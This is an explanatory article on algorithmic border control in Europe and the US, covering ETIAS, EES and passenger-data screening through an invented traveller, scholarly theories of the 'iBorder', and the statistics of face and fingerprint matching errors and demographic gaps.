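# Algorithmic border control and the spread of border decisions into remote risk scoring

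## How can a border decision be taken before anyone reaches the border?

Algorithmic border control is the use of computer systems to decide, or to help officers decide, who may travel to a country, enter it and stay there. The systems compare a traveller's form answers, airline booking details and camera or fingerprint records with government databases and statistical rules about risk. Much of this can happen days or weeks before the traveller meets a border guard. Yang, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues (2024), in *Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders*, count a decision as automated when a machine takes it alone, as when an e-gate opens, or when a machine flags someone and an officer then decides. They add that fairly simple software can be enough. Much of the work is database lookup without machine learning.

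Governments want early checks because they hope for shorter queues and earlier warning of forged documents, overstayers and people they consider dangerous. People crossed the EU's external borders 593 million times in one year, based on Commission data reproduced by the documentation centre CDE Almería. According to a draft law from the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate legislation, border guards cannot check a travel document against their databases until its holder is standing in front of them, unless an airline has sent the passenger's details ahead.

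### One trip, from the form to the flight home

Anna Novak, an invented traveller, is a 41-year-old optician from Manchester with a British passport. She wants to spend ten days in Amsterdam. She does not need a visa, the permission a consulate grants after examining an application, because British citizens can make short visits without one to the Schengen area, the European countries that have abolished checks at their shared borders.

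Some states instead ask visa-exempt visitors to obtain a travel authorisation, a lighter permission than a visa, online before departure. The American one, ESTA, has operated since 2008, according to The Connexion's *ETIAS, EU electronic visa-waiver, could be delayed until 2027*, and Britain has its own, the ETA. The European version, ETIAS, has not yet launched. It depends on new biometric border checks that are running badly, and Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported in August that the EU had postponed the launch indefinitely. By mid-October there was still no date, and Rowland (2026), in *ETIAS*, thought a start in 2026 unlikely. If Anna travels in December 2026, she skips this step.

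If ETIAS were running, though, Anna would pay €20 and enter her name, nationality, passport details, email and home addresses, education, current occupation and the first country she plans to visit. Yang and colleagues also list questions about criminal convictions and stays in conflict zones over the past ten years. The central system would then check her answers against other EU databases. Frontex, the EU's border and coast guard agency, expects software to approve about 97% of applications within minutes, without an official reading them (*ETIAS/EES*).

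The other 3% would produce a hit, an automated screening result that sends a case for further examination. Staff in Frontex's Central Unit would check the hit and pass it to a National Unit in one of the participating countries, which would make the final decision. According to *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos*, from the British consumer organisation Which?, an applicant who has to supply more information could wait up to 14 days, and one called to an interview up to 30. Sorting cases into streams that get more or less scrutiny is called triage, and it accounts for most of the form's appeal to officials, who would not have to examine 97 of every 100 applications. But the 97% figure is a forecast for a system that nobody has used yet. If it is right, 30,000 of every million applications will need human review.

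An approved authorisation would last three years or until Anna's passport expired, whichever came first. The Government of the Netherlands says the authorisation would normally cover stays of up to 90 days in any 180-day period. Border guards would still check the other entry conditions when she arrived, so she could still be refused entry.

Booking the flight triggers a check that already exists. The airline creates a passenger name record (PNR) containing the itinerary, the ticket details, Anna's name and the name of whoever made the booking, such as her brother. PNR is commercial data and is only as accurate as what the customer typed. At check-in the airline also collects advance passenger information (API), which is mostly her flight and the identity details copied from her passport.

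For flights from outside the Schengen area, the airline sends both sets to a Passenger Information Unit, a national office that screens travellers before the plane arrives. The unit compares everyone on board, including EU citizens, with profiles and with watchlists of people an authority wants stopped or examined. If Anna's booking produces a hit, officers can be waiting when she lands. Yang and colleagues found that all member states except one had also extended PNR collection to flights within the EU.

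The carrier can also stop a passenger at check-in. Frontex says that under ETIAS, the airline, bus or ferry company would have to turn away anyone without a valid authorisation. *Algorithmic Truth-Making* (Eskiduman, 2026) describes the same arrangement as already in force for the American ESTA and the British ETA. If an air passenger fails this check, an airline employee enforces the border decision at her home airport, before she leaves.

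At Amsterdam airport, Anna goes through the Entry/Exit System (EES), which replaces the passport stamp with a central digital record. On her first visit since its launch, a border guard scans her passport, takes her fingerprints and photographs her face. According to Which?, registration takes from seconds to a few minutes. Once ETIAS exists, the passport scan will also trigger a query about her authorisation. If she uses an e-gate, the machine typically checks that the passport is genuine, then that her face or fingerprint matches it, then that she has a valid right to enter. If the biometric comparison fails, an officer checks her identity by hand.

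The EES has not yet operated fully as designed. eu-LISA (2026), the agency that runs the EU's large databases, says the system started on 12 October 2025, and in March 2026 it expected to complete the roll-out on 10 April. Macdonald (2026), in *EES faces more operational constraints at checkpoints*, writes that by August border authorities were reporting that they had to switch the system off when too many travellers arrived at once. A formal grace period ended on 6 September, but Corry (2026), in *NINE EU member states quietly given extra time*, reports that nine member states received permission to delay full enforcement. Liang (2026), in *EU lets 9 Schengen countries delay full EES biometric checks*, adds that the permission is informal and has no end date. So whether a visitor in late 2026 gives fingerprints may depend on the airport and the length of the queue.

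The EES starts counting Anna's permitted days when it records her entry and stops when it records her exit. If she stays too long, the database shows the overstay without an officer having to check her passport stamps, and a guard can refuse her entry the next time she comes. VisasNews, citing Commission figures from spring 2026, reports 32,000 refusals of entry, almost 7,000 of them for an earlier overstay and nearly 800 for a threat to internal security.

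The totals had grown by August, when The Brussels Times' *EU's digital border system blocks 1,500 serious security threats since rollout* (2026) reported over 160 million recorded entries and exits and over 50,000 refusals, or roughly one refusal for every 3,200 recorded crossings. The Commission described over 1,500 cases as a serious security risk. The totals do not show how many of these an ordinary passport check would have missed, though the headline credits the system with all of them. Border guards also refused people when they stamped passports by hand.

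The EU now wants to move part of the arrival check to the traveller's phone. On 1 December 2026, negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament provisionally agreed on a law that will allow the launch of an EU digital travel application, according to the Council of the EU's *EU agrees on digital travel system to make travel easier* (2026). The governments' negotiating position would let Anna submit her EES data before she travels and reuse the same digital credentials for ETIAS or a visa. Under a Council draft of the law, the app could also notify her that an "advance border check" is complete, and she could let the airline collect her API from it. The app would be optional, and travellers would still have to carry the physical document, according to heise online's *Biometric Surveillance*. The app is not yet in operation, but if it works as the drafts describe, a guard will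 examine Anna's document while she is still in Manchester.

### Matching a name, matching a body, inferring a risk

A hit can come up at almost any point on this journey, and the word covers findings of very different kinds.

Some hits come from comparing a name or a document number with a list. A passport number is either on the list of stolen passports or not. Names are less reliable because people share them and officials spell them differently, and software that tolerates spelling variants will match Anna Novak with other Anna Novaks. Her date of birth may quickly show that she is someone else. Such a hit claims that she is one particular person on the list, and she can show that this is false.

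Other hits come from comparing a body with a record. An e-gate performs verification when it compares Anna's face with her passport photograph to test whether she is the person the document describes. Searching a whole database for her fingerprints is identification, which tests whether she is anywhere in it, perhaps under another name. Both depend on measuring similarity, so they can go wrong even when every record is correct. Yang and colleagues mention that fingerprint readers may work badly for children and for people with worn fingertips, including some guitarists.

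Risk inference requires no earlier record of Anna. A screening rule combines traits such as age range, nationality and occupation, and a hit means that she shares those traits with people whom the authority associates with overstaying, crime or disease. She has very little to disprove, because she is a 41-year-old British optician and nobody has mistaken her for someone else. Passenger Information Units already compare travellers with profiles, and ETIAS will apply screening rules of this type to its applicants.

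Eskiduman argues that the core question at borders has shifted from "Who is admissible?" to "Which information is admissible?" This describes a disputed fingerprint match well but a screening rule less well, because a screening rule can produce a wrong conclusion about a traveller even when all the information about her is correct.

Real systems mix these operations. The planned ETIAS watchlist will name people suspected of terrorism or other serious crime, but also people whom the authorities have reasonable grounds to believe *will* commit such an offence. Even an accurate match with that list can therefore rest on someone's forecast. Unlike a screening rule, though, that forecast is based on what someone knows about a named individual.

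### From consuls and shipping lines to passenger data

Governments were stopping travellers abroad long before they had databases. Under the US Immigration Act of 1924, immigrants needed a visa from an American consul before they sailed, and shipping lines that brought people without one faced fines. The political scientist Aristide Zolberg later called this arrangement "remote control". The fines mattered as much as the visas because they gave carriers a reason to inspect papers at the port of departure and leave doubtful cases behind. Britain adopted the method for airlines and ferries in the Immigration (Carriers' Liability) Act 1987, with a penalty of £1,000 per passenger, and the Schengen countries committed to carrier penalties in their 1990 convention.

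This arrangement harms people seeking asylum the most. They usually must reach a country's territory or border before they can claim protection there, and they often cannot get a visa. Eskiduman points out that European states expect carriers and pre-border filters to stop people before they can submit a claim. The 1951 Refugee Convention remains in force, but fewer people get close enough to a border to claim protection under it.

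Consular control did not cover citizens of visa-exempt countries, who arrived more or less unannounced. Australia began to close this gap in 1996 with an electronic authority that travel agents and airlines could request for a passenger. The attacks of September 2001 made advance checks widespread. In November 2001 Congress required airlines flying to the United States to send passenger lists ahead electronically and to give the customs service access to PNR on request. American officials could then run the data through the Automated Targeting System, which compares travellers with watchlists and risk rules. In 2007 Congress also ordered an online authorisation for visa-exempt visitors, which was introduced a year later as ESTA.

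Other countries copied both the collection of passenger data and the requirement for travel authorisation. The EU adopted a directive on advance passenger information (API) in 2004 and one on passenger name records (PNR) in 2016, and in 2017 the United Nations Security Council required all member states to build the capacity to collect and analyse PNR. Britain introduced its Electronic Travel Authorisation (ETA) in 2023. Governments also negotiate access to each other's records. Digital Watch's *EU–US draft data pact allows automated decisions on travellers* describes a draft agreement that would expand the US Department of Homeland Security's access to biometric data on Europeans in exchange for continued visa-free travel.

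### The main systems in December 2026

Yang and colleagues recount that the EU built its databases for separate, fairly narrow jobs and then widened their uses. Eurodac, the fingerprint database for asylum cases, has also served law enforcement since 2013. The EU is now connecting the databases so an officer can search several at once. eu-LISA (2026) reported that the first phase of a new Eurodac went live on 12 June 2026, together with a common search portal, a shared store of identity data and a shared biometric matching service. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) runs both US systems listed here.

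| System | Operator | People covered | Data held | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry/Exit System (EES) | eu-LISA centrally; national border guards | Non-EU nationals on short stays | Passport data, fingerprints, facial image, entries and exits | In operation since October 2025; nine states may delay full enforcement |
| ETIAS | eu-LISA (software); Frontex and National Units (decisions) | Visitors from 59 visa-exempt countries | Answers on the application form, watchlist; no biometrics | Planned; no launch date |
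| Visa Information System (VIS) | eu-LISA centrally; consulates and border guards | Mainly applicants for short-stay visas | Visa application data, fingerprints, facial image | In operation since 2011 |
| Eurodac | eu-LISA centrally; asylum, border and police authorities | Asylum applicants and irregular migrants | Mainly fingerprints and facial images | In operation since 2003; first phase of new version since June 2026 |
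| Schengen Information System (SIS) | eu-LISA centrally; national police and border guards | People under an alert: banned from entry, wanted or missing, for example | Alerts, identity data, fingerprints, palm prints, facial images, some DNA | In operation since 1995; renewed in March 2023 |
| ESTA | CBP | Visitors under the US Visa Waiver Program | Answers on the application form | In operation since 2008 |
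| Automated Targeting System | CBP | Travellers to and from the United States, citizens included | PNR, API, results of watchlist and risk-rule comparisons | In operation |

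## What is the iBorder, and what does the idea add?

Flying from Manchester to Amsterdam, Anna Novak encounters the border in an airline's booking system and at a check-in desk before she reaches a border guard. Holger Pötzsch, who studies media and culture at the University of Tromsø, named this arrangement in a 2015 article, "The emergence of iBorder". The iBorder is the apparatus of biometrics, data surveillance and automation that attaches the border to individual bodies and devices. In *iBorder* (2015), a conference talk that condenses the article, Pötzsch argued that borders depend much less than they once did on territory and physical barriers. They now reach people wherever they are, and private companies carry out some of the border control.

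In the slides for *iBorder* (2015), Pötzsch describes biometrics as acting on bodies, data surveillance on networks, and automation on machines. The apparatus identifies particular people and also mines data on whole populations for patterns, so that officials can pick out whoever departs from them. Using one name for both can hide the difference between matching people to records and drawing inferences about them from patterns.

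Many of his examples of prediction came from outside border control. The slides list US National Security Agency surveillance programmes that Edward Snowden had exposed two years earlier, and drone strikes that targeted people for their patterns of behaviour. ETIAS, which the EU legislated for in 2018, will fit the description better than most of that list.

### The letter "i"

The prefix in "iBorder" comes from the media theorist Mark Andrejevic, who had already coined iWar, iBusiness and iCulture, as Pötzsch recounts in *Seeing and Thinking Borders*. Pötzsch uses the prefix to refer to six tendencies.

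The iBorder informationalises the body, which means it turns a face or fingertip into a record that officials can search and copy. For example, when an asylum seeker gives fingerprints in Greece, Eurodac stores them, and an official in Germany can find them.

It also individualises the border. A barrier across a road stops everyone who comes along it, but the EES counts each visitor's days separately. As Anna sits in an Amsterdam café, her permitted stay is running down, while the Dutch woman at the next table has no limit on hers.

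The iBorder also implicates people in controlling others. Thousands of ordinary bookings show what is normal on a route, and a booking looks odd only in comparison with them. It is interactive because results feed back into the system. Officials will use overstays recorded by the EES to help choose the risk indicators for ETIAS, whose decisions will in turn affect who travels. It infringes on privacy. German authorities, for example, extract data from asylum seekers' smartphones to check their identities, a practice that Pfeifer (2021) analyses in *Intelligent Borders?*. It also intimidates, because governments justify it by pointing to dangers, as the European Commission did with its count of serious security risks in the EES.

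The list is loose. The slides for the same talk leave out "interactive", and infringing and intimidating don't require digital technology, since a secret police force with paper files can do both. The theory depends mostly on informationalising the body and individualising the border.

### The record that stands in for the person

Surveillance scholars use the term "data double" for the record of a person held in databases. Officials and machines base their decisions on this record instead of on the person. Pötzsch writes that data doubles exist independently of the bodies they represent and limit what those people can do.

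Suppose Anna flies home when long queues have led the guards to switch off the EES, so nobody records her exit. Anna is back in Manchester, but her data double is still in the Schengen area and becomes an overstayer after 90 days. On her next trip, the guard will see the overstay on a screen before she says anything. An old boarding pass may clear it up, but she has to know that she needs one. openDemocracy's *Our data doubles* argues more generally that when many people use a transnational database, their use can lead to false entries and false links between bodies and data.

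Pötzsch connects the data double with the "dividual", a term from the philosopher Gilles Deleuze's 1990 essay on societies of control. "Individual" literally means "indivisible", but Deleuze thought newer forms of power no longer dealt with whole people, only with pieces of them, such as a code or a sample. He used his collaborator Félix Guattari's example of a city where residents open barriers with an electronic card, which may fail on a given day or between certain hours. For Deleuze, the barrier matters less than the computer that tracks each person's position and decides whether to let them through. An ESTA works much like that card. *Seeing Like a Border* (Andrejevic and Volcic, 2021) applies the same idea to biometrics, which let physical space change for each individual, so that a gate can open for one passenger and stay shut for the next.

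The terms "data double" and "dividual" are worth keeping apart, although Pötzsch treats them as synonyms in a published conversation with Brambilla. Anna's data double is a copy of her, and she can ask someone to correct a fault in it, such as the missing exit stamp. A screening rule treats her as a dividual, using only a few pieces of data about her without needing the full copy.

### iBordering

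Pötzsch uses a second term, iBordering, for the practices by which officers, travellers and machines use or resist the apparatus. A fingerprint reader is part of the iBorder. Examples of iBordering include a guard switching the reader off to clear a queue and a migrant damaging his fingertips so that it cannot match them.

The distinction between a border system's potential and its actual performance guards against exaggerating its control. A technical specification describes what a system could do if everything worked, so a critic who reads only specifications will end up describing total control. Pötzsch takes this warning from the political scientist William Walters, who asks researchers to study "technological work", the everyday labour that makes machines function. On this view, someone who wants to understand the EES should watch it being used in an arrivals hall.

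In the conversation, Pötzsch says that practices from above and from below can each reinforce or undermine a border regime, so iBordering does not divide neatly into officials who control and travellers who resist. A businesswoman who joins NEXUS, the US and Canadian scheme for pre-approved travellers, hands over her biometrics for a shorter queue and makes the system a little more normal for everyone else.

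### Does a profile produce its suspect?

Pötzsch also claims, more boldly, that border technologies help produce the identities they supposedly only process. He quotes the media scholar Rita Raley, who writes that building a profile of a terror suspect and then acting on it has "the effect of producing that life, that body, as a terror suspect". Scholars call this performativity, by analogy with utterances such as "I pronounce you married", which bring about what they describe. Pötzsch and Brambilla assert this claim without testing it, and how to test it depends on what it means.

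A profile can give people a status they did not have before. *The deep border* (Amoore, 2021) describes the case of Amara Majeed, a Muslim American woman whose photograph the Sri Lankan authorities published in April 2019 among those of suspects in the Easter Sunday bombings. Amoore attributes the mistake to facial recognition. The police issued a correction later that day, but Majeed suffered racist abuse and death threats. The label made her a suspect but not a bomber, and the police could correct it only because there was a fact about who she was.

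Profiles might also produce the statistics that seem to justify them. Suppose two groups of 10,000 travellers each include 100 smugglers, and a profile leads officers to search 2,000 people from the first group and 200 from the second. If they choose at random within each group, they will catch about 20 smugglers in the first and 2 in the second, entirely because they searched more people in the first. Anyone who simply counts arrests will conclude that the first group has ten times as many smugglers, and may search it even more next year.

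Officials could check for this by searching some travellers at random and comparing how often they find smugglers among people who fit the profile and people who don't. Equal rates would support Pötzsch, while a much higher rate among people who fit the profile would count against him, because the profile would have picked up a difference that already existed. The outcome they measure also has to be independent of the screening, which rules out refusals of entry, since a flag can cause a refusal.

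The nearest evidence comes from policing. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran a crime-prediction algorithm on drug records from Oakland, California. The algorithm would have sent officers back to the neighbourhoods where they already recorded most drug crime, although survey data suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly across the city. Because the study simulated patrols, it shows that the mechanism can work, but not how strongly it works at any border.

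The claim is hardest to establish for conduct, where treating someone as a risk is supposed to turn them into one. An example would be a visa applicant who is refused and then enters irregularly. Mathias Czaika and Mogens Hobolth (2016) studied 29 European states in the 2000s and estimated that a 10% rise in refusals of short-stay visas led to a 4 to 7% rise in irregular border entries. They looked at refusals of every kind, so the result does not isolate the effect of profiling. It is still the right sort of evidence, though comparing similar applicants who happened to get strict or lenient officers would be better.

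### Sources and rivals

The idea that borders are no longer found only at a territory's edge is older than most of the technology. In a 1999 lecture in Thessaloniki, the French philosopher Étienne Balibar said that borders were "no longer entirely situated at the outer limit of territories" but dispersed wherever someone controls the movement of information, people and things. His concern in the lecture, which opens his book *We, the People of Europe?* (2003), was citizenship. He feared that Europe was forming an apartheid against people from the South and the East while it created European citizens. Pötzsch describes the technology, which Balibar left out, but says less about who gets to belong.

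The iBorder idea draws more directly on the work of the geographer Louise Amoore. Amoore (2006), in *Biometric borders*, examined US VISIT, a programme that collected foreign visitors' fingerprints and photographs, and argued that travellers' bodies had become sites of encoded boundaries. By 2021 she thought that her picture of a border carried by moving bodies had "not quite been borne out". In what she now calls the deep border, the boundary lies inside a machine-learning model. An older system might apply a written rule, such as "nationality X and route Y means high risk", whereas a learned model can sort people into clusters whose edges move as data come in. Amoore writes that Majeed could say a description did not resemble her, but could not say that she was not close to a cluster. Amoore's account explains better than Pötzsch's why an inferred risk is so hard to contest, but it applies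 to fewer systems, because much border software still looks up names or follows human-written rules.

*La mise à l'écart des étrangers* (2003), by the political scientist Didier Bigo and colleagues, observes that visas let states police foreigners less at the border and more in their countries of origin. Pötzsch also borrows Bigo's "banopticon", a play on the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate. In the banopticon, surveillance singles out a minority for exclusion. Bigo's *The (in)securitization practices of the three universes of EU border control* (2014) separates the worlds of navies, border police and database analysts, each with its own practical sense of what controlling a border means. The singular in "the iBorder" can wrongly suggest that these professions agree.

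Chiara Brambilla uses the term "borderscape" for the shifting space in which state controls, migrants' journeys and public images of the border affect one another. She applies it to the Mediterranean between Europe and Africa, and in the conversation with Pötzsch she objects to the phrase "fortress Europe" because it reduces the border to exclusion and hides the struggle over it. The concept covers films about migration as well as fingerprint scanners. This breadth is useful for studying how people come to accept a border, but much less useful for finding out why a particular application failed.

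The legal scholar Ayelet Shachar, in *The Shifting Border* (2020), emphasizes law where Pötzsch emphasizes technology. Australia removed several islands from its "migration zone" in 2001, and in 2013 it extended the treatment to people who reach the mainland by boat without a visa. Someone standing on an Australian beach could then lack the ordinary right to apply for a visa there. Australia did this by changing its law, and needed no computers to do it. Shachar argues that when a state moves its border, its duties to protect people should move as well. Her account also corrects Pötzsch's on an important point, because a guard needs legal authority to turn Anna away even if software has flagged her.

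### Fences, workarounds and failing machines

Pötzsch wrote that borders depended less than before on being physically impenetrable, but governments were building walls at the time. *A Walled World* (2020), by Ainhoa Ruiz Benedicto and colleagues, counts 6 border walls worldwide in 1989 and 63 in 2018. Fourteen of them went up in 2015, the year Pötzsch published his iBorder article.

A defender of the iBorder idea can answer that fences and databases sort different people. Anna will never see the fence around Melilla, the Spanish city on the Moroccan coast, and someone who cannot get a passport will never reach an e-gate. The sociologist Steffen Mau similarly distinguishes a border that regulates nearly everyone's movement from an individualised border that filters out selected people. This defence is reasonable, but it limits the theory to how states treat travellers who have documents,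 so other theories are needed for those who have none.

Older ways of sorting have also survived inside the offices. Tazzioli (2024), in *If the border is not a downstream of technology*, replies to Amoore by criticising "technohype" and pointing out that paper-based registration persists. In June 2021 Greece declared Turkey a safe country for Afghans, Bangladeshis, Pakistanis, Somalis and Syrians. Officials could then use this list of nationalities, without a model or clusters, to declare asylum claims inadmissible if the applicants had come through Turkey. Tazzioli accepts that algorithms can do harm, but she wants researchers to trace how old criteria such as nationality combine with new ones, and to stop treating exclusion as something that technology brought.

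Migrants learn how border control systems work. Stephan Scheel's *Autonomy of Migration?* (2019) studies how people obtain and use Schengen visas under the Visa Information System, which stores applicants' fingerprints. Biometrics make it much harder to travel on someone else's visa. They are less effective against an applicant who uses a doctored bank statement to get a genuine visa in her own name, because fingerprints link her to the visa but don't show whether the statement is true. Scheel uses the term "appropriation" for such practices, in which people turn a means of control into a way to travel.

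Pötzsch's account allows for this because iBordering includes resistance. His examples include the Transborder Immigration Tool, an art project that electronically tagged water supplies and safe routes in the US-Mexico borderland. But Tazzioli points out that some people have much less room to resist than others. Amoore cites a Rohingya refugee in Bangladesh who told Human Rights Watch that it had seemed impossible to refuse data sharing, because refugees needed the smart card to get aid. Bangladesh sent the records of 830,000 refugees to the government of Myanmar, the country they had fled.

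The objection that machines fail is harder to answer. Pötzsch describes the iBorder as an "aura that attaches itself to the subject", but the EES does not seem to fit that description, since guards switch it off at busy times. Pfeifer does not assume that automated tools control borders smoothly, and examines how political talk of "intelligent borders" shapes them. Pötzsch makes a related concession in slides that distinguish the ambition of comprehensive control from the "messy realities" of daily use. A faulty system can still do damage, as when an EES failure made it look as if Anna had overstayed when she had not.

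Other writers resist the objection. Amoore argues that even the systems authorities withdraw have a lasting effect on a state's idea of what a border can be, and she gives the example of iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded trial that tried to read travellers' emotions. Tech Policy Press' *The racial necrotechnics that lead to death by design at automated borders* contends that deaths at such borders are the system working as designed. But if working and broken systems both count as evidence of the technology's power, no observation could count against the theory. A researcher could make Amoore's claim testable by checking whether each withdrawn system left something behind, such as a dataset, a rule still in use, or a team of officials who now expect a score. If a system left nothing of the kind, the claim is wrong about that system.

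Border scholars have recently applied some of this scepticism to their own vocabulary. Wille and Gerst (2026), in *Rethinking Complexity in Border Studies*, searched the archive of the *Journal of Borderlands Studies* in March 2025 and got 788 hits for "complexity". They found that the word was a loosely defined metaphor in most of the work they reviewed, which includes Pötzsch's article. Listing the many actors and devices at a border does not explain how they produce a border. Wille and Gerst therefore ask how these elements relate to each other, and then what capacity to act as a border emerges from their interaction. In Anna's case, neither the missing exit record nor the guard's power to refuse entry would send her home on its own, but the two together can if someone consults the database.

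Wille and Gerst advise researchers to study borders where they do not work smoothly, which makes the EES a good subject, and they invite others to test the framework on real cases. Critics have warned that talk of complexity may distract from power, and Wille and Gerst admit that they leave the role of power unresolved. They note that governments are meanwhile fortifying borders and that public debate treats borders as simple lines. This gap would affect Anna too, because a description of how a dozen elements jointly produced her overstay record does not tell her which official can delete it.

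## How is a traveller's face or fingerprint matched to a record?

Before correcting Anna Novak's overstay record, an official must know that it belongs to her. The EES checks this by comparing her face or fingerprints with those on file. The comparison shows only how similar they are, so someone has to decide in advance how much similarity counts as a match.

### From the camera to the score

At the border desk in Amsterdam, a camera photographs Anna's face and a scanner records her fingertips. Software then finds and aligns the face. If the image is blurred, dark or half hidden by hair, a quality check can reject it, and Anna has to try again. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software from around the world. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk on those tests, uses the term "capture envelope" for the conditions in which the software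 should work. In a strict version of this envelope, the head may turn no more than 5 degrees to either side.

The software then turns the image into a template, a list of numbers that describes the face. It uses a neural network trained on many photographs to give similar lists for two pictures of the same person and different lists for pictures of different people. Suppliers use their own formats for face templates, so an authority that changes supplier has to remake them all from the stored photographs. Fingerprint software has traditionally recorded the points where a ridge ends or splits in two.

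The system compares Anna's new template with the one from her passport photograph and produces a similarity score, say 3.142, on a scale specific to that product. Finally, it compares the score with a threshold. The same two photographs would open the gate at a threshold of 3.0 but not at 3.2. Grother points out that the system's owner sets the threshold to carry out a policy, so the border authority influences the decision even when no officer is watching.

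### One threshold, two errors

The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between two different people that score at or above the threshold. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between two images of the same person that score below it. Raising the threshold lowers the FMR but raises the FNMR, because the two sets of scores overlap. If Anna's tired face under a strip light scores 2.9 against her passport photo, and her sister's face scores 2.95 against the same photo, no threshold can let Anna through and keep her sister out. Better cameras or software can reduce both error rates at once.

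NIST's one-to-one results from March 2026 give an idea of how often a strict matching threshold rejects genuine travellers. An algorithm from Iris ID ranked 112th out of more than 350 on photographs from border crossings. At a threshold with a false match rate of one in a million, it wrongly rejected 1.08% of genuine pairs, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. If 50,000 honest passengers a day used e-gates with that algorithm, about 540 of them would be sent to a desk, though the leading algorithms would send fewer.

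The one-in-a-million false match rate describes comparisons between strangers. It is less reassuring for borrowed passports, because people will try to borrow one from someone who looks like them. Grother lists twins among the cases where the software fails.

False matches and false non-matches have opposite effects in verification and in identification, the search of a whole database. At the gate, a false match lets an impostor in, while a false non-match delays an honest traveller. In a watchlist search, a false match stops an innocent traveller, while a false non-match lets a wanted person through. Lowering the match threshold therefore makes travellers more likely to pass the gate but also more likely to be stopped by a watchlist search.

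### Searching a list

A search also gives the software many more chances to be wrong. If Anna is not on the list, each comparison has a probability of 1 − FMR of correctly finding no match. All N comparisons have to come out right, so the chance that she triggers at least one false alert is:

1 − (1 − FMR)^N

With a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million and 10,000 people on the list, an innocent traveller has about a 1% chance of being falsely matched to someone on it. An airport that searches 50,000 innocent travellers a day against the list should therefore expect roughly 500 false alerts a day. While this chance is small, it is approximately N × FMR, where N is the number of people on the list, so a list ten times as long produces about ten times as many false alerts even though each comparison is just as accurate.

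The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent, but they aren't quite, because they all use the same photograph of Anna. If the photograph is blurred, or if her face resembles many others, she may match several people on the list at once. False matches then cluster, so fewer travellers trigger an alert than the formula predicts, but some trigger one on every trip. Some software also departs from the formula in how list size affects false alerts. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* (2022) describes one algorithm whose false alerts grow in proportion to the list and one whose false alerts do not, and Grother adds that for some algorithms the rate stays roughly constant.

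A search can also run without a threshold. In what Grother calls an investigation, the software returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps the eight with the highest scores, for a person to review. If the wanted face is not in the database, all eight are wrong, and the reviewer must reject them all to avoid a false match. This may suit a detective who has time to check each candidate. For automated uses such as aircraft boarding, NIST considers a threshold appropriate, because false positives must be rare and people seldom step in.

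### How accurate is face recognition now?

Two University of Calgary studies of border watchlists described a much weaker technology. In *Watchlist Risk Assessment using Multiparametric Cost and Relative Entropy*, Lai and Yanushkevich (2020) reported that automated gates already sent about 3 in 10 travellers to manual control, and estimated that adding a face watchlist could raise this to at least 5 in 10. They tested a commercial product on a set of high-quality photographs and a set gathered from the web. At a low threshold, the web photographs produced false alarms among the people most likely to resemble others, while the high-quality photographs produced none. Raising the threshold removed the false alarms.

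The companion study, *Risk Assessment in the Face-based Watchlist Screening in e-Borders* (Lai, Yanushkevich and Shmerko, 2020), concluded that image quality was the main factor affecting the risk. This is a problem for watchlists because they often contain surveillance pictures of people who were not posing, so authorities may have the worst photographs of the people they most want to find.

The error figures in those studies are obsolete because the product dates from around NIST's 2013 tests. Grother illustrates the progress with two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, but two from 2024 and 2025 matched them strongly. Grother also put a 2004 self-portrait into a gallery of 12 million other people, and 2026 algorithms could find it from a later photograph in full profile. *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a page on NIST's results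 by the supplier Neurotechnology, reports that the best algorithm missed 0.12% of the people who were in a gallery of 12 million police photographs. The threshold for that search produced false alerts for 0.3% of people who were not in the gallery.

The finding about image quality has held up better. Grother still lists very poor images among the remaining causes of error, along with long-term ageing, childhood and injury. A picture of about 32 by 24 pixels can even score highly against a photo of a stranger. An authority that runs a modern search with such pictures may get high-scoring false matches when it expected no match.

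NIST's border tests use photographs from real crossings, which makes them more relevant than tests on photographs of celebrities. But NIST compares stored images in a laboratory, so the results don't account for passengers whom a kiosk failed to photograph or airports still running software from 2014.

### Who gets the false matches?

A single false match rate also hides large differences between groups. According to Grother's summary, NIST's 2019 study found higher rates for women, East Asian and African people, the very young and the old. The size of these gaps varied a lot between algorithms.

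Newer software has not closed the gap in false match rates between demographic groups. Grother reports results for an algorithm that the company Innovatrics submitted in 2023, using one threshold for everybody. When NIST compared different people of the same sex, age group and country of birth, the false match rate was about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, about 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or younger, and about 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. In a separate one-to-many test, NIST set each algorithm's threshold so that searches for Eastern European women produced a false alert about 1 time in 500. With its threshold set this way, one algorithm produced a false alert in 1 in 16 searches for East Asian women.

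Grother notes that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces. This suggests that the gap in error rates between demographic groups depends at least partly on how developers train their software, and that they could narrow it. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists how algorithms' false match and false non-match rates vary by age, sex and race, so a border authority can check these rates before buying an algorithm.

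The number of false alerts also depends on the make-up of the gallery being searched. Grother gives the example of an invented gallery of 100,000 people, of whom 20,000 belong to a group with a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 and 80,000 to a group with a rate of 1 in 10 million. The example assumes that nobody matches anyone from the other group. Searching 1,000 innocent people from each group produces about 200 false alerts in the smaller group and 8 in the larger. The false match rates differ by a factor of 100, but the false alerts differ by a factor of only 25, because the larger group has four times as many people in the gallery.

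If a watchlist consists mostly of people from one region, innocent travellers from that region will trigger more false alerts, even when the software is equally accurate for everyone. An authority cannot fix this with a better algorithm alone, but it can raise the match threshold or remove people who shouldn't be on the list.

### The Entry/Exit System

The EES uses both kinds of matching. On Anna's first visit, it compares her biometrics with those already registered, in case she has previously entered under another name. If it finds no match, the guard creates a file. On later visits, the system only has to verify that she is the person in that file, and it runs another search if verification fails.

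The EES stores a facial image and four fingerprints for visitors like Anna. Children under 12 do not give fingerprints, and visa holders' fingerprints stay in the Visa Information System (VIS). The EES keeps a file for three years after the last recorded exit, or for five years after the permitted stay ran out if no exit is recorded. Anna's missing exit would therefore also keep her data in the system for longer.

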